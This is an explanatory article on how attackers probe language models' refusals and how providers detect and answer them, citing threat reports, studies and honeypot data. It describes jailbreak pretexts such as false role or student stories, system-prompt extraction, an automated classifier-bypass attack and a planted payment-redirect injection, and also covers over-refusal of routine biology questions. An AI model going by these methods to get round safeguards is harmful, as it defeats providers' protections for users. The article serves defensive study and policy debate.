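# Exploratory Probing of Language Models: How Attackers Look for Weak Refusals, and How Providers Can Detect and Answer Them

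## What exploratory probing is and what it tests

Exploratory probing is sending messages to a language model mainly to learn how it responds, either before asking for something forbidden or instead of asking for it. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that run them, called providers, train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help writing malicious software, and add other safeguards. But a model may refuse a question in one wording and answer it in another, and someone who sends enough messages can find out where this happens.

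The phrase comes up in a review of attacks by Lakera, a company that sells a screening product for language-model applications. Lakera looked at 30 days of activity in late 2025, partly in applications that its product protects and partly in a game in which players attack AI systems. A "meaningful share" of the attempts, on its account, sought no immediate result and served to study how the model refuses, which Lakera likens to reconnaissance. It published no count of them and has protection to sell, so its list is more useful as a description than as a measurement. It named five kinds of probe, and the names are fairly plain:

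- An emotional shift changes the tone of a conversation, say from calm to distressed, while the request stays much the same.
- Contradictory or unclear instructions ask for things that cannot all be done, and the reply shows which instruction prevailed.
- An abrupt role change gives the model or the user a new identity partway through.
- Scattered formatting breaks the text up with odd spacing, symbols or code-like structure, to see whether the safeguards still recognise the content.
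- A request with no obvious harmful intent shows how the system behaves when nothing seems wrong, which gives the prober something to compare against.

An innocent user might send any of these messages because they are in real distress, are confused, or have pasted in a broken spreadsheet. A message is a probe because of the sender's purpose, which is usually not evident from the text.

### Jailbreaks, injections and authorised tests

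*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has no glossary entry for exploratory probing, but it does define related activities. It defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user tries to get round restrictions on the model's output. A prompt injection exploits the way applications combine untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party. In the indirect form, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the model will later read.

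Jailbreaking and probing differ in aim. Someone attempting a jailbreak wants the forbidden output, whereas a prober wants to know how the system reacts. In practice the two overlap, because a failed jailbreak also provides information. An adaptive attacker, who changes each attempt in light of earlier responses, learns as much from every refusal as from a probe. Prompt injection can also be used for probing. For example, someone could plant a harmless instruction in a document just to find out whether a model obeys it.

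Authorised testing differs from an attacker's probing only in permission, and a paid tester may send the same message as an attacker, word for word. Vassilev and colleagues describe red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often using an attacker's methods. Providers commission such testing. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions outside specialists in terrorism and child safety who test the company's models with difficult prompts, and a bug bounty programme that invites members of the public to test its defences.

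### The safeguards a probe may meet

A message to a commercial system passes several safeguards, and a refusal can come from any of them. The innermost is the model's own training, which teaches it to decline certain requests in its own words. How well this works varies a good deal between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on the company's own jailbreak tests for hacking requests, the GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. (Researchers more often report the reverse figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful objectives that an attacker achieves in a test.)

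Refusals can also come from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's messages. The operator, the business that builds an application on the model, usually writes it. If an airline tells its assistant to discuss only flights, the assistant should decline a cooking question that the model would otherwise answer. When instructions conflict, an instruction hierarchy sets which sources outrank others, for example the operator over the user.

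Guardrails are components separate from the model that check inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Many are classifiers, which are models trained to sort messages into categories such as harmful and harmless. Anthropic runs several at once, each for one type of harm. Its guide for developers, *Refusals and fallback*, lists the policy areas in which a classifier may decline a request, including hacking, biology, the development of competing AI models and attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. The classifier can act before the reply begins or cut it off partway. The guide warns that in most of these areas, benign work can also trigger a refusal. This is a false positive, an innocent message or account that a safeguard flags or blocks.

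An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running code or opening web pages, in pursuit of a goal. For Astra, OpenAI uses classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and stop the work if they find any. A ChatGPT user may then be asked to review the action, while a task sent through OpenAI's programming interface ends. OpenAI built these checks to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, but a prober who steers an agent towards odd behaviour could also trigger them.

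The outermost layer monitors accounts over time. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can reveal conduct that looks harmful only in aggregate. It can warn an account or, in severe cases, close it. Stateful detection means judging a message together with earlier ones, and batch-level monitoring means looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions or accounts at once.

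The outer layer's findings can also change how the inner layer responds. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Two users may therefore get different answers to the same prompt, so what a prober learns from one account may not hold for another.

### Why the refusing layer is hard to identify

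Developers can often see which layer acted. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases: a classifier's stop arrives with a special code, input that fails a validation check produces an error, and a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. The application's users see whatever the developer chooses to display. They may see no refusal, since developers can have a declined request passed automatically to another Claude model, which then answers it. Anthropic can also respond to a classifier's warning by adding instructions to the system prompt, and a refusal that follows would be in the model's own words even though a classifier had prompted it.

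The wording of a refusal is a weak clue to whether it came from the model or an external filter. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals without explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical. The small open model Llama-3.1-8B also mostly used one sentence. A user could easily mistake such a sentence for an external filter's canned message. Newer models vary their refusals more and give reasons, so their wording gives a different clue.

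Even people who build the defences have to guess whether a reply is a refusal. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of attacks and defences, searched replies for two lists of phrases. The first held three phrases that the study's own defences produced, and an outside prober does not have this list. The second was a longer list of phrases that models commonly use when refusing. The study needed it because every defence included at least a weak system prompt, which could cause a refusal by itself.

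### Refusal as a probability

Even when only one layer is involved, the same message can get different results on different attempts. A language model usually picks each next fragment of text at random, using probabilities it computes, and a setting called temperature makes the choice more or less random. A different fragment early in the response can turn a refusal into an answer.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often models give different kinds of reply to the same request. It tested four open models, without a system prompt, on 876 requests from two standard collections of harmful prompts. Each model received each request 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Another model sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew more than one kind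 of reply. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones.

If partial answers count as refusals, the average share of requests with mixed results falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. Some of this variation is also measurement error, because the sorting model sometimes gave different labels to identical replies. The four models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the percentages may not apply to large commercial systems. Refusals in those systems very likely vary too, because they also generally sample their replies.

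Lowering the temperature makes mixed results less common but doesn't eliminate them. On average, 19.4% of requests had mixed results at the highest temperature and 7.8% at the lowest, where the model should in theory give the same reply every time. Larsen thinks the remaining variation probably comes from tiny rounding differences in the hardware, in addition to the labelling errors.

The subject of the request mattered more. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies fell into the same category. 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. The refusal boundary, which divides the requests a system answers from those it refuses, is therefore better pictured as a zone in which the probability of refusal varies. Providers may place that zone among requests that are still harmless, which gives them a safety margin.

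Repeating a request usually isn't enough to get a full answer. Larsen found that 20 tries produced no full answer in 87% of the 3,504 combinations of request and model. The other 454 combinations produced at least one, and for the median combination among these, the expected number of tries was two. Copyright requests, which had the highest rate of full answers, probably make up a good part of the 454.

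### One request in two framings

Suppose somebody asks an assistant for the full text of a poem that may or may not still be in copyright. They send the plain request 20 times, each time in a new conversation. Then they send it 20 times with an added sentence saying that they are a teacher preparing a class. The numbers are invented:

| Framing | Refused | Answered | Refusal rate | 95% interval |
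|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 18 | 2 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| With the teacher's explanation | 11 | 9 | 55% | 34% to 74% |

The last column gives Wilson intervals, a standard way to show which underlying rates are reasonably compatible with a small sample. The intervals are wide and overlap slightly, but overlap doesn't settle whether the two rates differ, so a direct comparison is better. If the framing made no difference and the 29 refusals had fallen at random among the 40 attempts, a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur about 3 times in 100 (by Fisher's exact test). The observer therefore has fair evidence that the explanation lowers the refusal rate, but only a poor idea of how much. The observed gap is 35 percentage points, and a true gap anywhere from about 7 to 57 points is consistent with the data.

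A single attempt in each framing would have been almost useless. Even if the true refusal rates were 90% for the plain request and 55% for the teacher's version, the two attempts would end the same way 54% of the time, and about one time in 18 the plain request would be answered while the teacher's version was refused. Even 20 refusals out of 20 are compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 84%. Smaller differences take far more attempts to detect. Telling a refusal rate of 90% from one of 80% with reasonable reliability takes about 200 attempts in each framing.

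The 3% figure also holds only if the prober planned this one comparison from the start. Someone who runs ten separate comparisons with no real effect in any of them has roughly a one in four chance of seeing at least one gap this convincing. The attempts must also be independent, and on a deployed system they may not be. If the provider flags the account after the thirtieth message, the last ten meet a stricter boundary. Within a single conversation, once a classifier has declined one turn, Anthropic's interface can send later turns straight to the fallback model, so the prober may be testing a different model without noticing.

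Even if the difference is real, its cause is still unclear. The teacher's sentence added length and politeness as well as a legitimate purpose, and any of these might have caused the change. The change might have come from the model's training or from a classifier. The result also concerns only one poem.

### What a prober wants to know

The example shows that a prober may want to learn which topics the system blocks and which framings change the result. A prober may also want to learn which layer is acting, because the layers fail differently. Repeating a request may get past a refusal that depends on chance, but a classifier that reacts to a particular term will probably keep reacting to it. If the obstacle is account monitoring, every further attempt adds to the record.

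The remaining target is the system's own set-up. Lakera's *Q4 2025 AI Agent Security Trends* reports that attempts to extract the system's instructions made up nearly 60% of the attacks it observed. Lakera calls this information "a blueprint", since a system prompt may spell out the assistant's role, its tools and the limits of its policy. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a catalogue of attack techniques. Its entry *Discover LLM System Information* adds less valuable details, such as special characters that carry meaning for the model and keywords that indicate what functions it has. Another entry, *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, covers the tools and services an agent can access, and notes that an attacker may learn about them simply by asking. This helps the attacker choose targets, because an agent that can read a customer database or send email offers more to attack than one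 that can only talk.

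## Four views on how providers should treat probing

A provider that suspects someone of mapping its safeguards can watch the account, close it, say less in each refusal, or carry on and rely on the safeguards. People who work on the problem disagree about which is best, mostly because they worry about different things. Some see probing as an early warning that providers should act on. Others argue that safeguards ought to work even against someone who knows exactly what they block, in which case probing matters much less. A third group wants refusals to reveal less, and a fourth worries mainly about the innocent users whom a suspicious provider would treat as attackers.

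### Probing as an early warning

Lakera compares probing to reconnaissance, which implies that the defender has a chance to step in while the attacker is still studying the system. The company expects this phase to become more important as agents take on more complex work. That seems reasonable, since an agent that can send money or delete files may do its damage in one step, and a defender who waits for an openly harmful request may be too late.

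The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body whose staff test companies' safeguards by attacking them, recommends batch-level monitoring as part of a defence with several layers. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports an automated attack that got past classifiers at both Anthropic and OpenAI, using several hundred thousand queries against each. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will stop such attacks, because a classifier that judges one interaction at a time can't detect a pattern across many. Its researchers used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. UK AISI says repeated flags on a standard account would probably have led to a ban, and it counts such bans as an example of batch-level monitoring.

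According to this argument, the attacker's need for feedback is a weakness, because someone who has to send thousands of messages to find a gap leaves thousands of records, even if each message looks unremarkable by itself. But UK AISI's evidence comes from an attack with enormous traffic. Lakera's list of probes includes a single change of tone and a request with nothing visibly wrong in it, and these give a provider far less evidence to act on.

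### Safeguards that hold when the attacker knows them

The opposing view originated in cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users can change at will, has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the principle more briefly: "The enemy knows the system being used."

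Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue against relying on secrecy to protect AI systems. They concede that hiding a well-built system's design can make it harder to attack, since attackers must first work out what they are facing. But a designer who relies on secrecy may overestimate the system's safety, and secrecy also shuts out people who might have found and reported flaws, which exist whether or not anyone publishes them. Hall and colleagues don't conclude that a company must disclose every detail, and they describe their position as a way of reasoning about what to disclose and to whom.

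Machine-learning researchers had already adopted the principle for their own tests. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) discuss adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, such as a slightly altered image. They advise anyone who evaluates a defence to assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works. A defence may keep some information secret, but normally only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't learn anything about it by querying the system. A random choice made afresh for each input can meet these conditions, but a single random number added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

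The refusal boundary is a poor secret by these standards. Attackers can learn it by probing the model with queries, and it is awkward to replace because moving it changes which legitimate requests get through.

Anthropic acts on much of this view. It has published a detailed account of which hacking-related requests the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model should block and which they should allow. It also publishes system prompts for its consumer applications, and says that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk and that it doesn't try to prevent this. But its stated purpose in publishing the account of the classifiers is to start a discussion about where to draw the lines, so calling Anthropic a follower of Kerckhoffs would be an overstatement. The account also doesn't list the wordings that get past the classifiers. Someone who follows the principle strictly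 would want the safeguard to withstand an attacker who knows both its purpose and how it works.

No provider can promise that yet. UK AISI says it has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested. Kerckhoffs's principle gives designers a standard to aim at, but it helps less when a provider's safeguards have gaps today and some of its users are looking for them.

### Saying less in a refusal

The case for reticence is that if the gaps exist, anything that slows the search for them may be worth having. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a study of guardrails for agents by researchers at Amazon's cloud business and the University of Oregon, illustrates this with a rent payment. A user asks an agent to adjust the payment in line with a landlord's notice. An attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to send the money to a different account, and the guardrail blocks the transfer.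 If the guardrail explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the attacker knows to forge a second record. If it returns only a fixed message that the request can't go through, the attacker learns little, but the agent gives up without adjusting the payment.

Man and colleagues therefore prefer a message that restates what the user authorised, rather than silence. In this case, the user had authorised a new amount but not a new recipient. The message lets the agent correct the payment without giving the attacker a condition to fake. They still think explanations need great care. In their tests, explanations from a guardrail without special training helped attackers more than a fixed refusal did. They note that Amazon's own Bedrock Guardrails product returns a fixed message written by the operator.

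Anthropic takes a similar position on refusals that involve child safety. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German-language page with the prompt in English, says that when Claude declines a request on these grounds, it should state the principle but not which cues it noticed, what test it applied or where the limit is, because "narrating the boundary teaches how to reframe around it."

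The idea is older than chat assistants. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, describes defences that hide information from attackers who repeatedly query a classifier, for instance by adding randomness. It warns that these defences don't always help. When some defenders hid the gradient, which shows how small changes to an input affect the model's output, attackers got round this by training a substitute model. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) says such defences make evasion harder but reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. However, it cites an earlier study in which choosing at random among varied classifiers made reverse engineering harder with little loss of accuracy.

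Some researchers go further and question Kerckhoffs's principle, which is the usual reason for distrusting obscurity. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) takes Kerckhoffs to require that a system withstand "unhindered probing", and objects that this makes security look like a game biased in the attacker's favour. A provider of a hosted model doesn't have to permit unhindered probing, since it controls the accounts, the number of messages and the replies. This control seems to be the best reason for treating a language model differently from a cipher, which an enemy can capture and study at leisure. It doesn't justify relying on obscurity alone, but few people defend that. Hall and colleagues accept hiding as one measure among many, so the disagreement is over how much it adds and who is worse off because of it.

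### People whom providers mistake for attackers

Harsh responses to suspected probing often hurt innocent people, since distressed or confused users can send the same messages as probers. Suppose that one in a thousand conversations with a sudden change of tone comes from a prober, and that a detector catches every prober while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. These figures are invented and generous, yet the detector would flag about ten innocent people for each prober. If the provider answers a flag with a curt refusal or a closed account, some of those ten lose help when they most need it. In the prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic instead tells Claude that if a distressed person asks for information that could be used for self-harm, it should withhold the information and respond to the distress. Anthropic also tells Claude not to speculate about users' motives.

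Users can trigger safeguards even when their prompts contain no odd wording or emotion. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Silicon Canals reported that its biology classifiers were sending routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to a weaker model. Users who write untidy prompts face a further risk, because if they respond to a refusal in the obvious way, by rewording the request and trying again, a monitoring system may flag that as suspicious too.

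Independent researchers have a more organised case. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask AI companies for two commitments. One is a legal safe harbour, which promises legal protection for good-faith research that follows the company's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The other is a technical safe harbour, which protects safety researchers from having their accounts moderated or suspended. In return, according to a summary published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, researchers would protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business. The protection would apply even if the research exposed the company to criticism. Longpre and colleagues say companies could make these commitments without making misuse worse.

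One of their concerns is that a company can use its rules against people who embarrass it. The artist Reid Southen told VentureBeat that Midjourney, an image-generator company, banned him three times over his investigation of its output, which cost him nearly $300. He said the first ban came within eight hours of his investigating and posting the results. His case concerns images, but a company could ban a language-model researcher in the same way.

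A technical safe harbour is harder to provide than a legal one. A court can examine a researcher's conduct afterwards, but an automated system has to decide during the test whether forbidden requests come from a researcher, and attackers can claim to be researchers. Advance registration would help, but it would let the company choose its critics. UK AISI developed its attack on accounts that were safe from bans, which shows that exemptions are possible. Longpre and colleagues are in effect asking for something similar for researchers without government backing.

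Secrecy can also harm people who never learn that a safeguard has affected them. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 originally limited the quality of its help with some advanced AI development without notifying the user, although its restrictions on hacking and biology came with a visible notice. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that users should be told when a tool won't do what they ask, and Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible. It had publicly defended the restriction as a way to slow down people willing to break its terms. Still, a hidden safeguard gives a prober very little to learn from, and the episode suggests that it is hard to withhold that information from attackers without deceiving customers.

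### Is the system prompt a secret worth protecting?

The dispute over secrecy is sharpest for system prompts. Lakera's word "blueprint" suggests that it thinks a leaked prompt gives attackers real help. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, takes nearly the opposite position. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that developers should not use it as a security control. Even without the exact wording, attackers can work out many of the prompt's restrictions by using the application and watching what happens.

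OWASP accepts that leaked prompts can cause harm. One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. An attacker who reads this might look for a way round the limit. If the attacker succeeds, the error was to make a language model responsible for the limit. OWASP recommends enforcing the limit in a separate system that the model can't override, and keeping passwords and permission structures out of the prompt.

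People disagree partly because they have different prompts in mind. Anthropic's published prompts mostly concern tone, subjects to avoid and care for users, and contain little that would help anyone break into a database. A company's agent, however, may have a prompt that names internal tools and describes an approval process. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for its coding and office agents. He also asked Fable 5.1 about a rule that he couldn't find in the published text, and its answer attributed the rule to additional instructions for particular features. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Willison concludes that important parts remain unpublished.

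OWASP has the stronger argument about design. A system prompt is easy to replace but also easy to extract, so it fails the second of Carlini and colleagues' tests, and a developer should assume that attackers will read it. Some developers may still have reason to keep their prompts private, because doing so may slow an attacker down. The delay is most useful when it gives monitoring time to detect the attempt. Lakera and OWASP give reasons for their positions, but neither measures how much knowing the prompt helps an attacker.

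### How organisations combine the views

The prompt for Fable 5.1 reflects parts of all four views. Anthropic publishes it, as an advocate of open design would, and so reveals a fair amount about where Claude's boundaries lie. Yet Anthropic also uses the prompt to limit what Claude reveals about them. Claude is to say less when a conversation "feels risky or off", and to avoid explaining what would bring a drawing closer to a copyrighted character. Anthropic treats some refusals as warnings. After declining a request on child-safety grounds, Claude must approach the rest of the conversation with extreme caution, and after declining to reproduce song lyrics, it must also decline reworded versions. But Claude must also treat people kindly and make no negative assumptions about their judgement.

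These views are partly compatible. A company can be open about its general policy, say little about why it refused a particular message, and watch for repeated attempts. UK AISI made a similar compromise when it published its attack. It told Anthropic and OpenAI before the announcement, described the method publicly, and withheld the attack texts, the code and some details. The views conflict when a provider has to decide about one user. It can't explain a refusal fully and also keep the explanation from a prober, and it can't restrict every suspicious account without restricting some confused or distressed people.

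### The questions on which the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and it comes down to five questions:

- Is probing a distinct stage of an attack? The hope of an early warning depends on some interval between studying a system and attacking it. If most attackers ask for what they want at once and learn from the refusal, the warning arrives with the attack.
- Do the cues work? Emotional appeals, role changes, contradictory instructions and strange formatting may alter what a model refuses, or they may do very little. A provider has a weak case for suspecting people over cues that do nothing, and if a cue works reliably, repairing the safeguard may do more good than watching for the cue.
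- What does a refusal teach? An attacker usually learns that the request failed, whatever the message says. Reticence is worth its cost to innocent users only if an explanation adds much to that.
- Can a provider recognise probing? It may have to do so from one person's messages, or from attempts that an attacker has spread across many accounts so that none looks unusual.
- Which response does more good than harm? Even a provider with a good detector must choose between watching, warning, restricting and banning. A determined attacker may open another account the same day, while an innocent customer may lose months of work.

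## Is probing a separate stage of real attacks?

To show that probing is a separate stage, someone would have to follow the same attacker over time and observe low-stakes tests, then an attack that used what the attacker learned from them. Published records of this kind are rare, and Lakera's claim about probing is based on a different kind of evidence.

### What Lakera's data can support

Lakera presents probing as a tactic that became structured in the last quarter of 2025, but data from a 30-day window can't show a change. The company says the window matches what it saw throughout the quarter but gives no figures for earlier periods.

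Lakera didn't report how many attacks were probes, but its other findings suggest a rough upper limit. Nearly 60% of attacks sought the system's instructions, and the next-largest category was attempts to get restricted content. If Lakera gave each attack a single goal and counted probing as one of the goals, probes can't have outnumbered attempts to get restricted content, and the two together can't have made up much more than 40% of attacks. Probing would then account for about a fifth of attacks at most. Lakera may have sorted the attacks differently, in which case this limit doesn't apply.

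Some of the attempts came from players of Lakera's game, Gandalf: Agent Breaker, but on the page that introduces the full report, Lakera describes the snapshot as production traffic and doesn't mention the game. Players are invited to attack. Trying odd things to see what happens is a normal way to play, and a wrong guess presumably carries no penalty, so a game will probably produce more exploration than a bank's chatbot does. Nobody outside Lakera can tell how many of the probes came from players.

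Intent is also hard to read from a prompt. Lakera lists role framing and code-like formatting as the two leading techniques for extracting system prompts, but it lists abrupt role changes and scattered formatting as probes. The main difference seems to be whether the message also asks for something. Suppose someone who wants a chatbot's system prompt first gives the chatbot a new identity, planning to ask for the prompt next. If the chatbot rejects the identity and the person gives up, the log contains only a role change with no visible aim, even though the person had already begun an attack.

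The fifth kind of probe, a request with no obvious harmful intent, is harder still to attribute to an attacker. Lakera could assume that everyone in the game was attacking, but in a customer's application it would have needed some other reason to count a harmless-looking request as a probe, such as the messages around it. Lakera doesn't explain what that reason was.

Lakera may well have better evidence than it has published. It reports that indirect attacks succeeded after fewer attempts than direct ones, so it presumably grouped attempts by attacker or by session. The same grouping could show how often a probe came before an attack. Without that analysis, calling the probes "reconnaissance" is an interpretation, and Lakera has a commercial interest in it because it sells detection.

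Trade coverage has made the claim sound firmer. *AI Agent Attacks in Q4 2025 Signal New Risks for 2026* (Underhill, 2025) reports Lakera's findings under a heading about attackers who probe agents before exploiting them. It adds no evidence about the order of events, so it shouldn't count as a second source.

### What Google saw attackers do

The clearest published sequence is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). An actor that the group links to China asked Google's Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a system that was already compromised. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The actor then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which security specialists practise breaking into systems, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. The actor went on to begin many other requests with the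 same story, including ones about phishing, particular software and email services, and web shells, which give an intruder control of a web server.

This looks like learning, and Google Threat Intelligence Group describes it that way, but the first message in its account was a real request about a real target. The actor learned from the refusal what they would have learned from a probe, and the second attempt both tested a new story and succeeded as an attack. A provider waiting for a harmless-looking first phase would have missed this attack, although it could still have stopped later uses of the story if it had reacted to the first use.

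The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros, also known as Muddy Water, behaved similarly. When Gemini refused requests for help developing malware, the group tried posing as a student with a final project or as the author of a paper. At one point it gave Gemini a script containing the address of its own control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. The group probably would not have used live material if it had only been testing refusals.

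Google's two later reports describe more cases, but the order of probing and attack is no clearer in them. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how the Chinese group APT31 posed as a security researcher trying out a tool and had Gemini analyse ways of attacking specific American targets. Another Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week and triggered its safety systems, and Gemini did not produce the forbidden capabilities. The May edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that some state-linked hackers began their work on vulnerabilities by trying to jailbreak the model by giving it a persona. One actor, UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a security expert and then asked about flaws in routers and other devices. In these cases the false story appears at the start of the work, with no visible testing before it.

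Google Threat Intelligence Group also says that during 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hacking and propaganda groups it tracks. This can be consistent with these pretexts if attacking a model is treated as different from misusing it. The hackers mostly wanted help with code and research, as other users do. Refusals got in the way of that work, but the hackers had little reason to study them for their own sake.

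A high volume of prompts doesn't by itself identify probing either. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report, the North Korean group APT45 sends thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check attack code. In the February report, a campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to train another model to imitate it. Google Threat Intelligence Group fairly describes this kind of extraction as systematic probing, but the senders wanted the responses themselves rather than a gap they could use for a later request.

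Google sees only what happens on Gemini and publishes only the cases it finds instructive. An attacker who seems to arrive with a story ready could have tested it on another company's model, on a freely downloadable one, or from an account that Google never connected to them. So the reports are good evidence that attackers adapt after refusals, but much weaker evidence that they did no testing first.

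Anthropic studied a larger set of cases, 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose accounts with enough detail to sort their techniques using ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. The accounts had used AI for all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, including reconnaissance. But reconnaissance in ATT&CK means studying the intended victim, such as a company's staff and network, so the finding is not evidence that any of the accounts had probed Claude's refusals.

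### Scans that look for models

There is good evidence of a separate reconnaissance stage for one task, finding models to use. The security company GreyNoise runs decoy systems, called honeypots, that record attempts to attack them. Some imitate servers running Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own machines. Between October 2025 and January 2026, these Ollama honeypots recorded 91,403 attack sessions.

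Most of these came from one campaign. From 28 December, two IP addresses generated 80,469 sessions in eleven days and tried more than 73 model endpoints, the points where software can send requests to a model. The senders tried both OpenAI's and Google's request formats and asked for models from every major family. GreyNoise thinks they were looking for misconfigured servers that would pass requests on to a commercial model at the owner's expense.

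The most common message was "hi", which appears 32,716 times in GreyNoise's count. Others asked how many American states there are, and some were empty. GreyNoise thinks the senders chose them to find out which model would answer without setting off alarms. No provider would refuse such messages, so the senders could learn from the replies that a model was present, and perhaps which one, but not what it refuses.

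GreyNoise attributes the campaign to a professional attacker who was building a list of targets, mainly because both addresses had a long history of attempts to exploit other software, covering more than 200 vulnerabilities between them. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because the decoy had no commercial access to steal and so couldn't show what the attacker would have done with it. A second, smaller campaign tried to make servers connect to outside machines, and GreyNoise thinks security researchers or bug hunters were probably behind it. Even with full records, GreyNoise had to guess at the purpose of both campaigns.

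The scan also makes Lakera's list harder to interpret. A greeting or a question about geography would fit its category of requests with no obvious harmful intent. If similar scans reached the applications that Lakera protects, some of the requests it counted as probes of refusal may have had nothing to do with refusal.

### How people who attack models describe their work

Interviews can help show what attackers were thinking, which logs don't record. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions and asked each for further names. They also asked participants to share their screens and demonstrate an attack. Some participants worked on professional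 red teams, but most attacked models in their own time.

Participants' accounts don't divide neatly into study and attack. One participant described starting out curious about whether a model would do something, then ended up spending an hour or two on trial and error. Most participants other than the professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt, and they generally worked out their approach as they went. Inie and colleagues describe this using an idea from Donald Schön, who wrote about how practitioners think while working. In his account, a single action in an unfamiliar case can explore the situation, test a move and test a hypothesis at once. Participants didn't have separate words for these things either. One said they would call milder experiments "analyzing, probing, experimenting, just a whole bag of words like that."

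Participants' record-keeping also suggests that probing is not usually a separate stage. Someone who maps a model's refusals now in order to attack later needs to remember what happened, yet most participants had no structured system for tracking their prompts or the replies, and many thought they should have one. However, one participant kept a spreadsheet that scored different models, and another described crossing a list of attack approaches with a list of sensitive attributes, such as race and disability, to see where a model was most likely to fail. The second method is close to a separate mapping stage, and its purpose was to find bias.

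Inie and colleagues also report that participants saw approaches stop working from week to week as developers kept updating their models. A careful record of what a model refused would soon have been out of date, so it made more sense to test at the time of use.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to criminals. The participants said they had no malicious intent, and the researchers defined the activity as non-malicious and done by hand. Many participants were playing. They also worked with early systems and probably worried little about the risks a hacker might face, such as exposing an operation to investigators. Still, the Chinese-linked actor in Google's first report went through much the same cycle of attempt, refusal and revision for a serious purpose.

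The interviews also suggest that one person may do the testing and another the attacking, which a provider's logs would tend not to show. Participants borrowed techniques from one another through Twitter, Reddit and private groups, and even professionals relied on Twitter to build their collections. A market for jailbroken models makes this easier. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that some underground services claim to have their own models but actually run on jailbroken commercial ones, so their customers don't need to study refusals themselves. In such cases there is still a testing stage, but it doesn't happen on the account that does the harm.

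### Reconnaissance in MITRE's catalogue

Security specialists have a standard vocabulary for the stages of an attack, and Lakera's use of "reconnaissance" may match it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the catalogue of attacks on AI systems, groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate goals. In the July 2026 version, reconnaissance means gathering information about an AI system, actively or passively, to plan future operations. Testing what a model refuses could fit that definition.

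Trend Micro's *MITRE ATLASとは何か?* (2025), a Japanese guide to the catalogue, listed six techniques in this category in May 2025, and none of them tests refusals. Attackers search technical publications, research on known vulnerabilities, the target's websites and app stores. They also scan for systems they can reach and identify the outside data sources that a model draws on. The closest technique to testing refusals is active scanning, which in MITRE's description includes looking for public chat agents and emailing an organisation to see whether the reply seems to come from an AI. GreyNoise's campaign would fit easily here.

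MITRE describes something closer to refusal testing in its entry on prompt crafting. Attackers use what they know about a system to write prompts that get past its defences, and may revise a prompt until it works consistently. Here, trial and error is part of making the attack. MITRE also has a separate tactic called discovery, in which attackers learn about a system before deciding what to do, but it mainly describes them doing this after they have gained access.

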